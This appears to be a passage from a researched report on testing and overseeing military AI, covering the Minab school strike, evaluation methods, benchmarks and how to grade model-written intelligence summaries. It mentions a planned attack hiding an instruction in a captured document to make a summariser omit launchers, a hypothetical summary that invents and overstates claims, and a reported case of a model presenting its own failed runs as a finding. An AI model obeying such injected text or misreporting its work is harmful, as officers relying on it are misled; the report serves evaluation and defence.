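People familiar with the strike also blamed humans in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The outlet explained that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the military had identified the base at Minab, a fixed site, long before. That makes the first possibility in the table unlikely but leaves the other two open, since a program can rank a fixed site as easily as a moving one.

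The distinction between human and machine error matters less for oversight. By the Pentagon's account, people decide on strikes, so a person was in the loop at Minab, and the approval did not protect the school. Approvers who looked at the target file would have seen the same wrong label as any software that used it. A source outside the file would have helped. Semafor notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. A recent satellite image would have shown the playground.

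Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have to refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. These measures address the suspected cause directly, but Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If commanders did bypass the warnings in February, better warnings will not help unless someone has to deal with them before the strike can go ahead.

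### An inquiry that other units could not use

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab attack, which was enough to indicate that US forces had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official disagreed and told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

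That investigation reached Central Command in April. Cohen's sources say the command let only a handful of officers see it, although interviews with those involved could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake while they were still striking Iran. An evaluator can improve later decisions only if the people making them learn what went wrong.

President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October Bloomberg reported that aides to Secretary Hegseth had told staff to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although the report had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed the story.

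### The September 2026 hearing and the Pentagon's position

Minab was in the news when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that has no power to write laws, held its hearing on 16 September. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

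Oliverio reported that researchers and advocates had warned human approval may not be enough, but they had no more access to the military's files than other outsiders. The Minab strike supports part of their case, since it shows that an approved strike can still be a terrible mistake. It is weaker evidence that AI makes approval less effective, because nobody has established that AI affected the approval in that case.

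The Pentagon responds that people make the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring. A department official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". After the changes to Maven, officials added that the system does not select or remove targets by itself.

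Nothing in the public record contradicts these statements, but they do not address the witnesses' question of whether approval works. A commander may be fully responsible for a strike and still have approved it based on a ten-year-old description. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. To answer that, they would need to know how often the intelligence and the system had been wrong before, and whether the commander could have known this.

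### What case records leave out

Few wartime cases include a count of correct decisions. The 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003 are a partial exception, since that figure counts flights rather than the decisions crews had to make. The public total for the Iran war is about 13,000 targets, but dividing the one school strike at Minab by that total would not give an error rate. Reporters and the UN investigated Minab because so many children died there, while a strike on an empty warehouse mistaken for an arms depot might never be noticed.

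The parties sometimes disagree even about which strikes belong in the count. The UN mission also attributed an attack on a sports hall in Lamerd to the United States. The attack killed 22 people, five of them children, and the United States denies carrying it out.

Known errors are poor evidence of how many others reviewers stopped. If 40 wrong strikes get through, reviewers may have stopped 60 of 100 errors, a catch rate of 60%, or only 10 of 50, a rate of 20%. An officer at Central Command may well have noticed a playground in another photograph that February and taken the site off the target list. That decision would be as informative as the strike on Minab, but it killed nobody, so no inquiry would have looked into it, and any record of it is probably classified.

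Investigators also know that the aircraft was a Tornado, which makes the missing transponder reply look like an obvious reason for doubt. The crew had to interpret the missing reply without knowing how many friendly aircraft were flying that night with broken transponders. Reviewers who see a case only after a disaster may therefore blame a crew for missing a signal that would have meant nothing on most other nights.

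## Testing models and their users before fielding

Wartime records rarely include the mistakes that reviewers prevented, but testers can count them because they choose the cases and know the right answers in advance. The Pentagon divides this work, which it calls test and evaluation, into two broad kinds. In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions close to those of a real mission.

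### From the model to the mission

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how testers should adapt this process to AI. It draws on frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and the mission. These stages overlap in practice, and testers often have to return to an earlier one.

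In the launcher case, developers of the image-recognition software would start with thousands of labelled photographs, divided into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and developers use the validation set to adjust it. They hold back the test set until the end, because a model can do well on familiar photographs by memorising them.

The way developers divide the photographs affects the score. If they put pictures of the same truck, taken seconds apart, into both the training set and the test set, the score will be too high. If they train the model on desert scenes and test it on snow, it may fail, but the failure won't show much about how it would do in the desert. The department therefore recommends that professional testers help divide the data. Contracts can prevent them from doing so, since standard wording on "data" may not cover the datasets that a company used to build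 its model. Sometimes government testers can't query the model by itself and have to infer its faults from the behaviour of the whole product.

A model that passes its tests on its own may still fail once engineers connect it to cameras, maps and radios. A drone might compress its video to save bandwidth, or dust might cover the lens. The map might show the same red symbol whether the model is 60% or 98% confident. The Chief Digital and AI Office advises engineers to add components gradually and test often, which makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause. If engineers retrain the model to fix the fault, they have to test it again.

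The office lists 13 subjects for tests with users, including whether people can predict what the system will do, know its limits and cope with sudden increases in workload. It wants testers to judge training on representative service members instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews of hand-picked experts, and to measure awareness of the situation without relying only on people's own ratings. Above all, users' reliance should match the system's performance. If the software is worse in fog, officers should follow it less often then. The office found no ready-made way to measure the effect of a system's explanations, or the unexpected behaviour that can emerge when people and machines interact.

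In an operational test, a whole unit would hunt for launchers while an opposing team tried to fool it with decoys, nets and jamming. The results also inform the decision to field weapons that need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### Why testers cannot try everything

Suppose the software's performance depends on ten conditions, such as light, weather and camera angle, and each has five possible settings. There are then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

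Testers of conventional weapons can't try everything either, but they can, for example, fire a gun at a few ranges and estimate the rest, because its behaviour usually changes smoothly. They also know from physics where to expect abrupt changes, such as when a shell or an aircraft approaches the speed of sound.

A small change in the input to a machine-learning model can produce a very different output, and usually no theory predicts where this will happen. A model might correctly identify a drilling rig at noon and at dusk but misclassify it as a launcher at four o'clock, when the mast casts a particular shadow. The Department of Defense warns that standard statistical test plans tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is and to miss its worst behaviour.

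It therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned sample can be enough to measure the average. Testers have to search for the worst cases, using the result of each test to choose the next. After the four o'clock failure, for example, they would vary the shadow, the season and the length of the mast. Automated tools can do this quickly, but only with a realistic simulator, and the department says simulations are not yet ready for mission-level tests of AI.

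Software that makes no errors in 300 independent test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that limit applies only to cases like those in the sample, and an enemy will look for cases the sample didn't cover.

### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall measure how well software detects targets. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets it flags.

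*precision* = correct flags ÷ all flags

*recall* = correct flags ÷ all real targets

Suppose the software flags 90% of launchers and mistakenly flags 1% of other vehicles. Half the vehicles in the developers' test set are launchers, but in the farming district only one vehicle in a thousand is.

| | Test set | Farming district |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launchers | 5,000 | 10 |
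| Launchers flagged | 4,500 | 9 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 50 | about 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98.9% | about 8% |

The software is equally good in both places, but in the district about 11 flags are wrong for every one that is right. Ordinary vehicles there outnumber launchers by so much that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces this many errors.

Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, hides the problem. It rises from 94.5% on the test set to 99% in the district, even though the flags are much less trustworthy there. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in the district. The Department of Defense gives the similar example of a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless because it never warns of one.

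The earlier calculation of errors that get past a reviewer assumed that 10% of flags were wrong, which is a precision of 90%. To reach that precision in the district with the same recall, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles, a hundredth of its current rate. A commander who hears that a model is "99% accurate" should therefore ask how common the targets were in the test.

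Developers can raise precision by making the software flag only vehicles it is more confident about, but it will then miss more launchers, which lowers recall. Some developers combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which treats them as equally important. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall gets the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. An officer approving strikes near farms would probably choose the first model, and a ship's captain under missile attack would probably choose the second. The department wants testers to check that the developers' measure reflects what the people doing the mission care about.

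### Why a model's score does not predict its user's score

None of these figures measures how well an officer will do with the software. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by MIT researchers Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, illustrates the difference with two civilian tasks, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
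|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were poor at spotting fake reviews did better with an AI's help, but still worse than the AI alone. People who were good at identifying birds did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, presumably because they could tell when it was wrong. The AI scored the same on both tasks, but the people using it scored 21 percentage points higher on birds than on reviews.

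A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that benchmark, the combination tended to do better when the person was stronger at the task and worse when the AI was. As military software improves, adding a human reviewer may therefore lower average accuracy in some tasks, though few of these experiments resembled the work of a targeting staff.

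Users can also lose the benefit of a good model by mistrusting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* relays an account of the Pentagon's Air Combat Evolution program, in which test pilots could override an AI that flew the aircraft. They often did so too early because its tactics were unfamiliar, a problem that testing the AI alone would not have revealed.

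Testers should compare a person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases. Suppose officers identify 80% of vehicles correctly, the software 85%, and officers with the software 83%. The software makes the officers more accurate, but their changes make its answers less accurate overall. A commander might then retrain the officers, or show them the photograph before the software's label. The commander might also leave the process unchanged if the officers stop the most serious mistakes and add only minor ones, so testers need to record the kinds of error as well as the totals.

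CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* recommends "uplift" studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. The results are much less useful if the study doesn't also test the AI alone. Such a study would show that the software raised the officers' score from 80% to 83%, but not that the software alone scored 85%.

The comparison is also hard to run. Officers can't judge the same photograph twice because they may remember it, so testers need to randomly assign officers or photographs to the groups. Targets and software errors should be about as rare in the test as they will be in service, since people check less when errors are rare. Testers need nearly 700 decisions in each group to reliably tell 85% accuracy from 90%, and more if a few officers make them all.

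### The Defense Innovation Unit's call

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could run this comparison. The deadline was 24 March. Peck reported in Military Times that the unit wanted a "harness", software into which testers could plug any company's model. The harness would keep testing new models as companies released them, and score human-only, AI-only and combined performance on the same missions. Human experts would also assess workload and ease of use.

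The call requires two kinds of difficulty that ordinary model tests leave out. One is a degraded network, which the harness must simulate in a controlled, repeatable way. If an enemy jams the network, a language model in a distant data centre may answer slowly or not at all, leaving an officer who has relied on it for weeks to read thirty reports unaided. Cutting the link halfway through a test would show how much skill the officer has kept.

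The harness must also attack the models automatically. For a tool that summarises intelligence, one attack might hide an instruction in a captured document telling the model to ignore any mention of launchers. Testers could count how often the model follows the instruction and how often the officer notices. The second count matters more, because the summary may look normal.

Repeatable tests allow a fair comparison of companies, which the unit also required. But companies can learn to do well on a fixed set of attacks, while a human opponent will invent new ones. The harness would therefore complement operational tests, in which the opposing team can improvise, but could not replace them.

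### Language models on military benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. CSIS counted studies of language-model benchmarks on a research-paper site and found that the number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% dealt with defence, and most of those concerned cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count leaves out classified work, so the Pentagon may have done more testing than outsiders can check.

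The best-known public results concern escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries in a simulated crisis. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

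CSIS and Scale AI published a larger test, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, in March 2025. They gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other two models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) reports that the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India.

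Newer models have superseded all those tested in both studies, so the rankings are poor evidence about the models a headquarters would use today. The methods remain more useful, but they measure what a model tends to recommend, and escalation is sometimes the right choice. Differences in a model's advice for different countries are easier to interpret. If testers change only the country's name and the advice becomes more aggressive, they have found an inconsistency without having to decide which answer was right.

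Callahan, who works for Scale AI, proposes a test closer to targeting, in which testers would ask a model how to strike a command post near a school or clinic. They would check whether its answers include a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a way to disable the post without explosives, and whether they advise against the strike when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. People would have to grade many of these answers, because lawyers may reasonably disagree about what is excessive.

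Neither escalation study measured how well a model summarizes intelligence reports, or whether an officer notices what the summary left out. A model could therefore score well on a crisis simulation and still omit a detail like the drilling crew.

### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

CSIS argues that the Pentagon's main problem with AI is that leaders can't tell whether it works. Without tests based on military tasks, they can't decide which tools to buy or how much to trust them, and may make "bad decisions faster". CSIS would judge a model the way the army judges a junior staff officer, by whether it understands the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity.

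The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues in a policy memo that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It recommends that officials run benchmarks before awarding a contract and that the government take over work that vendors now lead. The president's June 2026 memorandum has since ordered standard test methods.

Some of these advocates may stand to benefit from more testing. CSIS proposes to build a suite of defence benchmarks, and Callahan's employer develops such tests. That doesn't make them wrong, but none of them shows that units with better evaluation make fewer mistakes. Testing only the model would also miss some faults. At Minab, officials' accounts point to an old database entry, which a benchmark with clean data would have missed. An operational test might have found the problem if testers had planted outdated files and checked whether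 anyone noticed.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon was shrinking the office that oversees its most realistic tests while researchers were calling for more evaluation. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to monitor weapons testing independently, according to Kirby's *Test subject*. In a memorandum dated 27 May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut more than half its staff. He called some of its work "redundant" and said it slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior officials replied that the cut might speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight.

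The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its tables show that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. The auditors found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. They warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

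The office's coverage is thinnest for the weapons the Pentagon is moving fastest to field. In February 2026, it oversaw just 15 of about 110 programs on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The armed services also run their own tests, so the other programs may still have been tested, but without this independent check.

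The administration then asked to cut the budget for operational test and evaluation by a further two-thirds, from $336.1 million in fiscal year 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Meanwhile, the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office more work on AI.

The House Appropriations Committee questioned the first round of cuts (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). It approved its own defence spending bill for 2027 on 24 June 2026, but by early December Congress had not passed a full-year defence spending act, and a stopgap law was funding the government. Such laws normally hold spending near the previous year's level, so the proposed cut had probably not taken full effect.

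The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, cutting off outsiders' access to earlier findings, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested that these reports were a key part of the office's job.

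### What delay costs

A serious version of Hegseth's argument about speed is that troops can die while they wait for a tool that works. Suppose a system to shoot down drones would save two soldiers a month, and testing delays it by four months. Eight soldiers would die because of the delay. If the test has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, it would save ten lives on average and be worth the wait. If the chance is 5%, it would save five on average, fewer than the eight lost to the delay.

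Nobody has published such figures for a real military AI system. The argument for skipping tests is strongest for defensive equipment that troops need immediately. It can also apply to targeting software, because officers working without it make mistakes too. If the software would prevent some mistaken strikes, civilians die while it is being tested. But this argument depends on the software reducing mistakes, which a commander can establish only by testing officers with and without it.

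To speed up testing, GAO recommended in a separate report that testers help plan programs from the start, test in repeated short rounds, use detailed digital copies of weapons and get regular feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It also suggests fielding AI in phases, starting with limited functions or selected users.

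The unit could start cautiously by running the launcher software for a month without showing its flags to anyone who approves strikes. Officers would work as before, and testers would later compare the officers' and the software's answers with the best available evidence. The unit would learn how each performs alone on real vehicles in the place where it plans to use the software, but it would still have to test the two together.

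## How people grade a model's outputs

Once someone has confirmed what a vehicle is, an evaluator can mark the software's flag right or wrong. A written summary is harder to mark because it can be accurate in one sentence, wrong in the next and misleading in what it leaves out. Comparing it automatically with a reference summary doesn't help much, since two good summaries of the same reports may share few words. Someone who knows the subject has to read the reports and judge whether the summary would serve the officer who relies on it.

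Researchers seldom grade AI-written reports rigorously. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who work from public sources, covers several studies that had AI write reports, but only one that graded them rigorously. In that study, models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind a cyberattack. No study in the review measured whether people made better decisions with the AI's help.

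### A grading sheet for one summary

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets criteria for written analysis by US intelligence agencies. It tells analysts to describe their sources, explain uncertainty, separate facts from judgments and address what the reader needs. Each agency must regularly evaluate its products against these standards. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) applied the same standards to AI systems, which the directive does not mention.

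Suppose a language model summarizes the thirty reports about the farming district in four sentences, the first three of which cite reports by number. A completed grading sheet for the summary might look like this.

| Item | What the grader found | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Two launchers have operated here since Monday" (reports 4 and 11) | Wrong. Report 4 describes one long vehicle, and report 11 repeats report 4 | Yes |
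| "A truck with a mast stood beside the barn at 06:40 on Thursday" (report 17) | Correct | No error |
| "Troops are guarding the barn" (report 22) | Invented. Report 22 mentions men near the barn, without uniforms or weapons | Yes |
| "The truck is almost certainly a launcher" | Overstated. The analyst who wrote report 17 said "probably" | Yes |
| Omissions | Report 26, in which a villager mentions a drilling crew | Yes |
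| Usefulness | Does not tell the officer what could settle the question, such as a closer photograph | Yes |
| Style | Uses "here" without naming the district | No |

The grader opens each cited report and checks whether it contains the claim, because a citation alone proves little, as the sentence about troops shows. The grader also has to notice when two reports have the same origin, because the model has counted one sighting as two launchers.

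The directive gives percentages for words of likelihood, which makes the fourth sentence easier to grade. "Probably" means 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. The model changed "probably" to "almost certainly", which cut the stated chance that the truck is harmless from at least 20% to at most 5%. Analysts also state their confidence in a judgment, which depends on how good their evidence is. NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university, calls it nonsensical to write that one country "almost certainly will invade" another and then express low confidence in that judgment. A grader can mark this combination as a fault without knowing anything about either country.

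To find omissions, the grader should read the source reports and list the important facts before reading the summary. A grader who reads a well-written summary first may assume that it covers everything important.

### Errors of substance and errors of style

For each fault, the grader asks whether an officer with the corrected version might reasonably have acted differently. How small a mistake looks is a poor guide to how much it matters, because a one-digit typing error in a map reference could send a drone to the wrong farm. Practitioners seem to weigh faults similarly. In interviews for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), people who write and review reports on computer security incidents cared more about context and feasible actions than about spelling.

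Adding up points can hide a serious error. Van Gelder (2019), *the odni rating scale issues abound*, describes the official US scale for rating intelligence analysis. Raters score eight of the nine tradecraft standards from 0 to 3, so a simple total could reach 24. A report with terrible logic that is excellent in everything else would score 21, or 88%. Van Gelder prefers a rule that sets a minimum for the essentials. For the summary above, such a rule could fail the whole output for a single error that could change the decision.

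The research group Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it graded AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee, yet a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round in which none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

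### Who should grade

Graders should know the subject. An analyst who has worked on the district knows that farmers there drill wells with rigs that look like launchers, while a software engineer may not notice that the summary leaves this out. Graders also should not have written the prompt (the instructions the model follows), because its author knows what the summary was supposed to convey and may read that meaning into a vague sentence. A low grade would also reflect on the author's own work.

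Grading should be blind as far as possible, meaning that the grader does not know which model or person wrote the summary, how another grader marked it or what happened afterwards. A grader who has heard that the strike killed a drilling crew will find the omission of report 26 inexcusable, but may see it as sensible editing if the truck turned out to be a launcher. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming a text's author bias automated graders in both directions. Human graders may well react to such labels too, and hiding the author's name takes almost no effort. An evaluator can also mix in some human-written summaries to give the unit a fair comparison.

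### Measuring agreement

Two graders should mark each output separately, because one grader can be unreliable even after training. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience of marking essays graded 64 invented intelligence reports on a slightly shortened version of the official scale. They first spent two hours grading sample reports, comparing their marks and agreeing how to apply each criterion. The researchers then measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that graders give identical scores.

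| Graders whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Dropping the criterion on charts and other visual information raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, about as much as using six graders would have. A unit can therefore gain as much by removing a vague or irrelevant criterion as by doubling the number of graders. The graders in the study were new to intelligence work and judged invented reports. Experienced officers might do better, but real reports are harder to judge.

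When two graders accept or reject the same outputs, such as 100 summaries, evaluators often use Cohen's kappa to measure how much the graders agree beyond what chance would produce.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 80 | 6 |
| First grader rejects | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.88. Each accepts 86% and rejects 14%. If they had handed out those grades at random, they would still have agreed on

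*p*ₑ = 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76

of the summaries. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

If two graders each reject 14 of 100 summaries but only 8 of the same ones, they agree on 88% of the summaries. Most of that agreement comes from summaries that nearly anyone would accept. When one grader rejects a summary, the other agrees only 57% of the time (8 of 14). Both would still tell their commander that 14% of the summaries were bad, so matching totals do not show that graders see the same faults.

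Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If the graders had both accepted 44 outputs, both rejected 44, and again disagreed on 12, kappa would be 0.76. A unit that compares kappas from two tools should check that the tools have similar failure rates.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many bad summaries both graders missed. Each grader caught 57% of the bad summaries the other found. If every rejection was correct and the graders overlook faults independently, this suggests about 24 or 25 bad summaries in total. They found 20 between them, so four or five got past both. If they tend to overlook the same faults, the number missed is higher.

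Graders agree much more when the questions are narrow. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts graded 400 AI responses to hazardous situations on specific points, such as whether the model had identified the source of the risk. Their kappa was at least 0.97 on each point. Ten legal experts who graded AI output for *A comprehensive framework for legal dispute analysis* reached 0.81 on safety and harm but only 0.58 on style. Two graders are therefore more likely to agree on whether report 22 mentions troops than on whether the summary is "good".

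However, a grading sheet that is too easy to apply can measure the wrong thing. Some of Marcoci and colleagues' graders complained of "box-ticking", in which a report earned marks for separating facts from judgments under headings, even if it did so badly. The sheet should require graders to check whether the claim matches the source, and it should include a separate line for faults that nobody anticipated.

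### Settling disagreements

In the official US method, as van Gelder describes it, two raters discuss a report and agree on a rating, which a third then checks. A unit that also wants to know how reliable its raters are must save each rater's separate rating before the discussion, as *EmbodiSafety* did.

Many disagreements should end when both graders reread the source. If one of them overlooked report 26, that grader corrects the grade. If both read it but differ over whether a villager's remark mattered, a third expert decides and writes down why. The evaluator should not average the two grades, because a serious fault that only one grader noticed would then become a middling score. If the same dispute recurs, the evaluator should rewrite the instruction and have the graders regrade the affected summaries.

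### Where reference answers come from and how they mislead

A grader can check a summary against the source reports the same day, or against what was true, which may take months to emerge. A model can faithfully summarise a false report. For example, a summary that repeated the old database entry officials described after the Minab strike would have matched its source. A grader might still have caught the problem by asking how old the information was, since ODNI lists age among the things analysts should describe.

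The only way to tell whether a model uses terms like "likely" reliably is to compare its judgments with outcomes. Of 100 judgments that it calls "likely", between 55 and 80 should turn out to be correct. But a unit may never learn what a burnt-out truck had been, and an enemy will not disclose what launchers it has. The official scale does not depend on outcomes. For the standard on accurate judgments, its ratings are "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", according to Marcoci and colleagues. These labels seem to describe how plainly a report states its conclusion, so a report could rate well even if its conclusion is false.

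Rejected recommendations cause a further distortion. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the approver rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Refused | 90 | 60 | 150 |

If the unit investigates only the recommendations it acted on, the software appears to be wrong in 40 of 850 cases, or 4.7%, less than half its true error rate of 10%. The unit also never discovers that most of the refused recommendations were correct. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by finding out what the vehicles were in a random sample of the refused cases. That takes drones and analysts away from other work, which is presumably why units rarely do it.

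A system's own output can also later be used as evidence. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may see the effects of their decisions through the same data systems that informed those decisions, and so infer outcomes instead of observing them. Suppose the software labels the drilling rig a launcher and a drone destroys it. The software then labels the wreck "launcher, destroyed", and the unit's database records a success. A month later, a language model processes the entry and writes that launchers are known to use the district. The next long truck there looks more suspicious, and a grader who checks the new summary against the database will find the mistaken entry as a source for the claim.

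To break this circle, the unit has to record where each entry came from and keep the system's own labels out of the reference answers. It also needs some evidence from other sources, such as a report from the ground or an analyst who examines the photographs without seeing the system's label. A person's approval doesn't necessarily make an entry independent, because the approver may only have confirmed what the software displayed.

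### The labour

If two experts each grade the same 200 outputs a week, at six minutes per output, the grading takes 40 hours a week, which is one full-time job. If they disagree on 12% of the outputs, a third expert needs another six hours to settle those 24 cases at 15 minutes each.

A grader can check four sentences against the reports they cite in six minutes, but searching thirty reports for omissions takes an hour at two minutes per report. Having two graders do this for all 200 summaries would take 400 hours a week, the work of ten full-time staff. A unit could instead search for omissions in ten summaries chosen at random, which would take two graders 20 hours in total. It could also reuse a fixed set of cases for which experts have already listed the facts a good summary must include.

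Looking for faults is also quicker than confirming every strength. Van Gelder points out that verifying that a report considered all the plausible alternatives, for example, may take a rater as much work as the report took its writer. A rater who only has to find serious problems can stop sooner, although the writer then gets less feedback.

These hours come from the same analysts whose time the software is supposed to save. If each summary saves 50 minutes of reading, 200 summaries save about 167 hours a week. The initial grading, the third expert's decisions and the search for omissions take 66 hours, or about two-fifths of that. A busy headquarters will be inclined to skip this work, and Annett and Giordano expect the same temptation when operations move fast. To save time, it is better to grade a random sample of the 200 carefully than to grade all of them carelessly.

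### Automated graders

Many developers now ask a language model to grade another model's output. It can check every claim in 200 summaries against its source within minutes, and it doesn't get tired. But the grades depend heavily on which model gives them. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three models judged the same set of answers in a safety test. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8% of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2%. The researchers had predicted that each pair would agree on at least 85% of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% (a kappa of about 0.53). A unit could therefore nearly halve its reported fault rate by changing the grader, even if its outputs were no better.

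The grader's instructions can matter even more. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged research proposals that experts had also assessed. With a standard prompt, it caught 5% of the unsound proposals and accepted every sound one. With a stricter prompt, it caught 56% but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An evaluator who rewords the prompt halfway through a year therefore can't compare grades from before the change with those from after it.

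Automated graders also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when models and people rated how wordy some texts were, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The paper also warns that a panel of several models doesn't remove a bias they all share. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that AI is lenient in university marking. A lenient grader would be a particular problem for a headquarters that wants to find faults.

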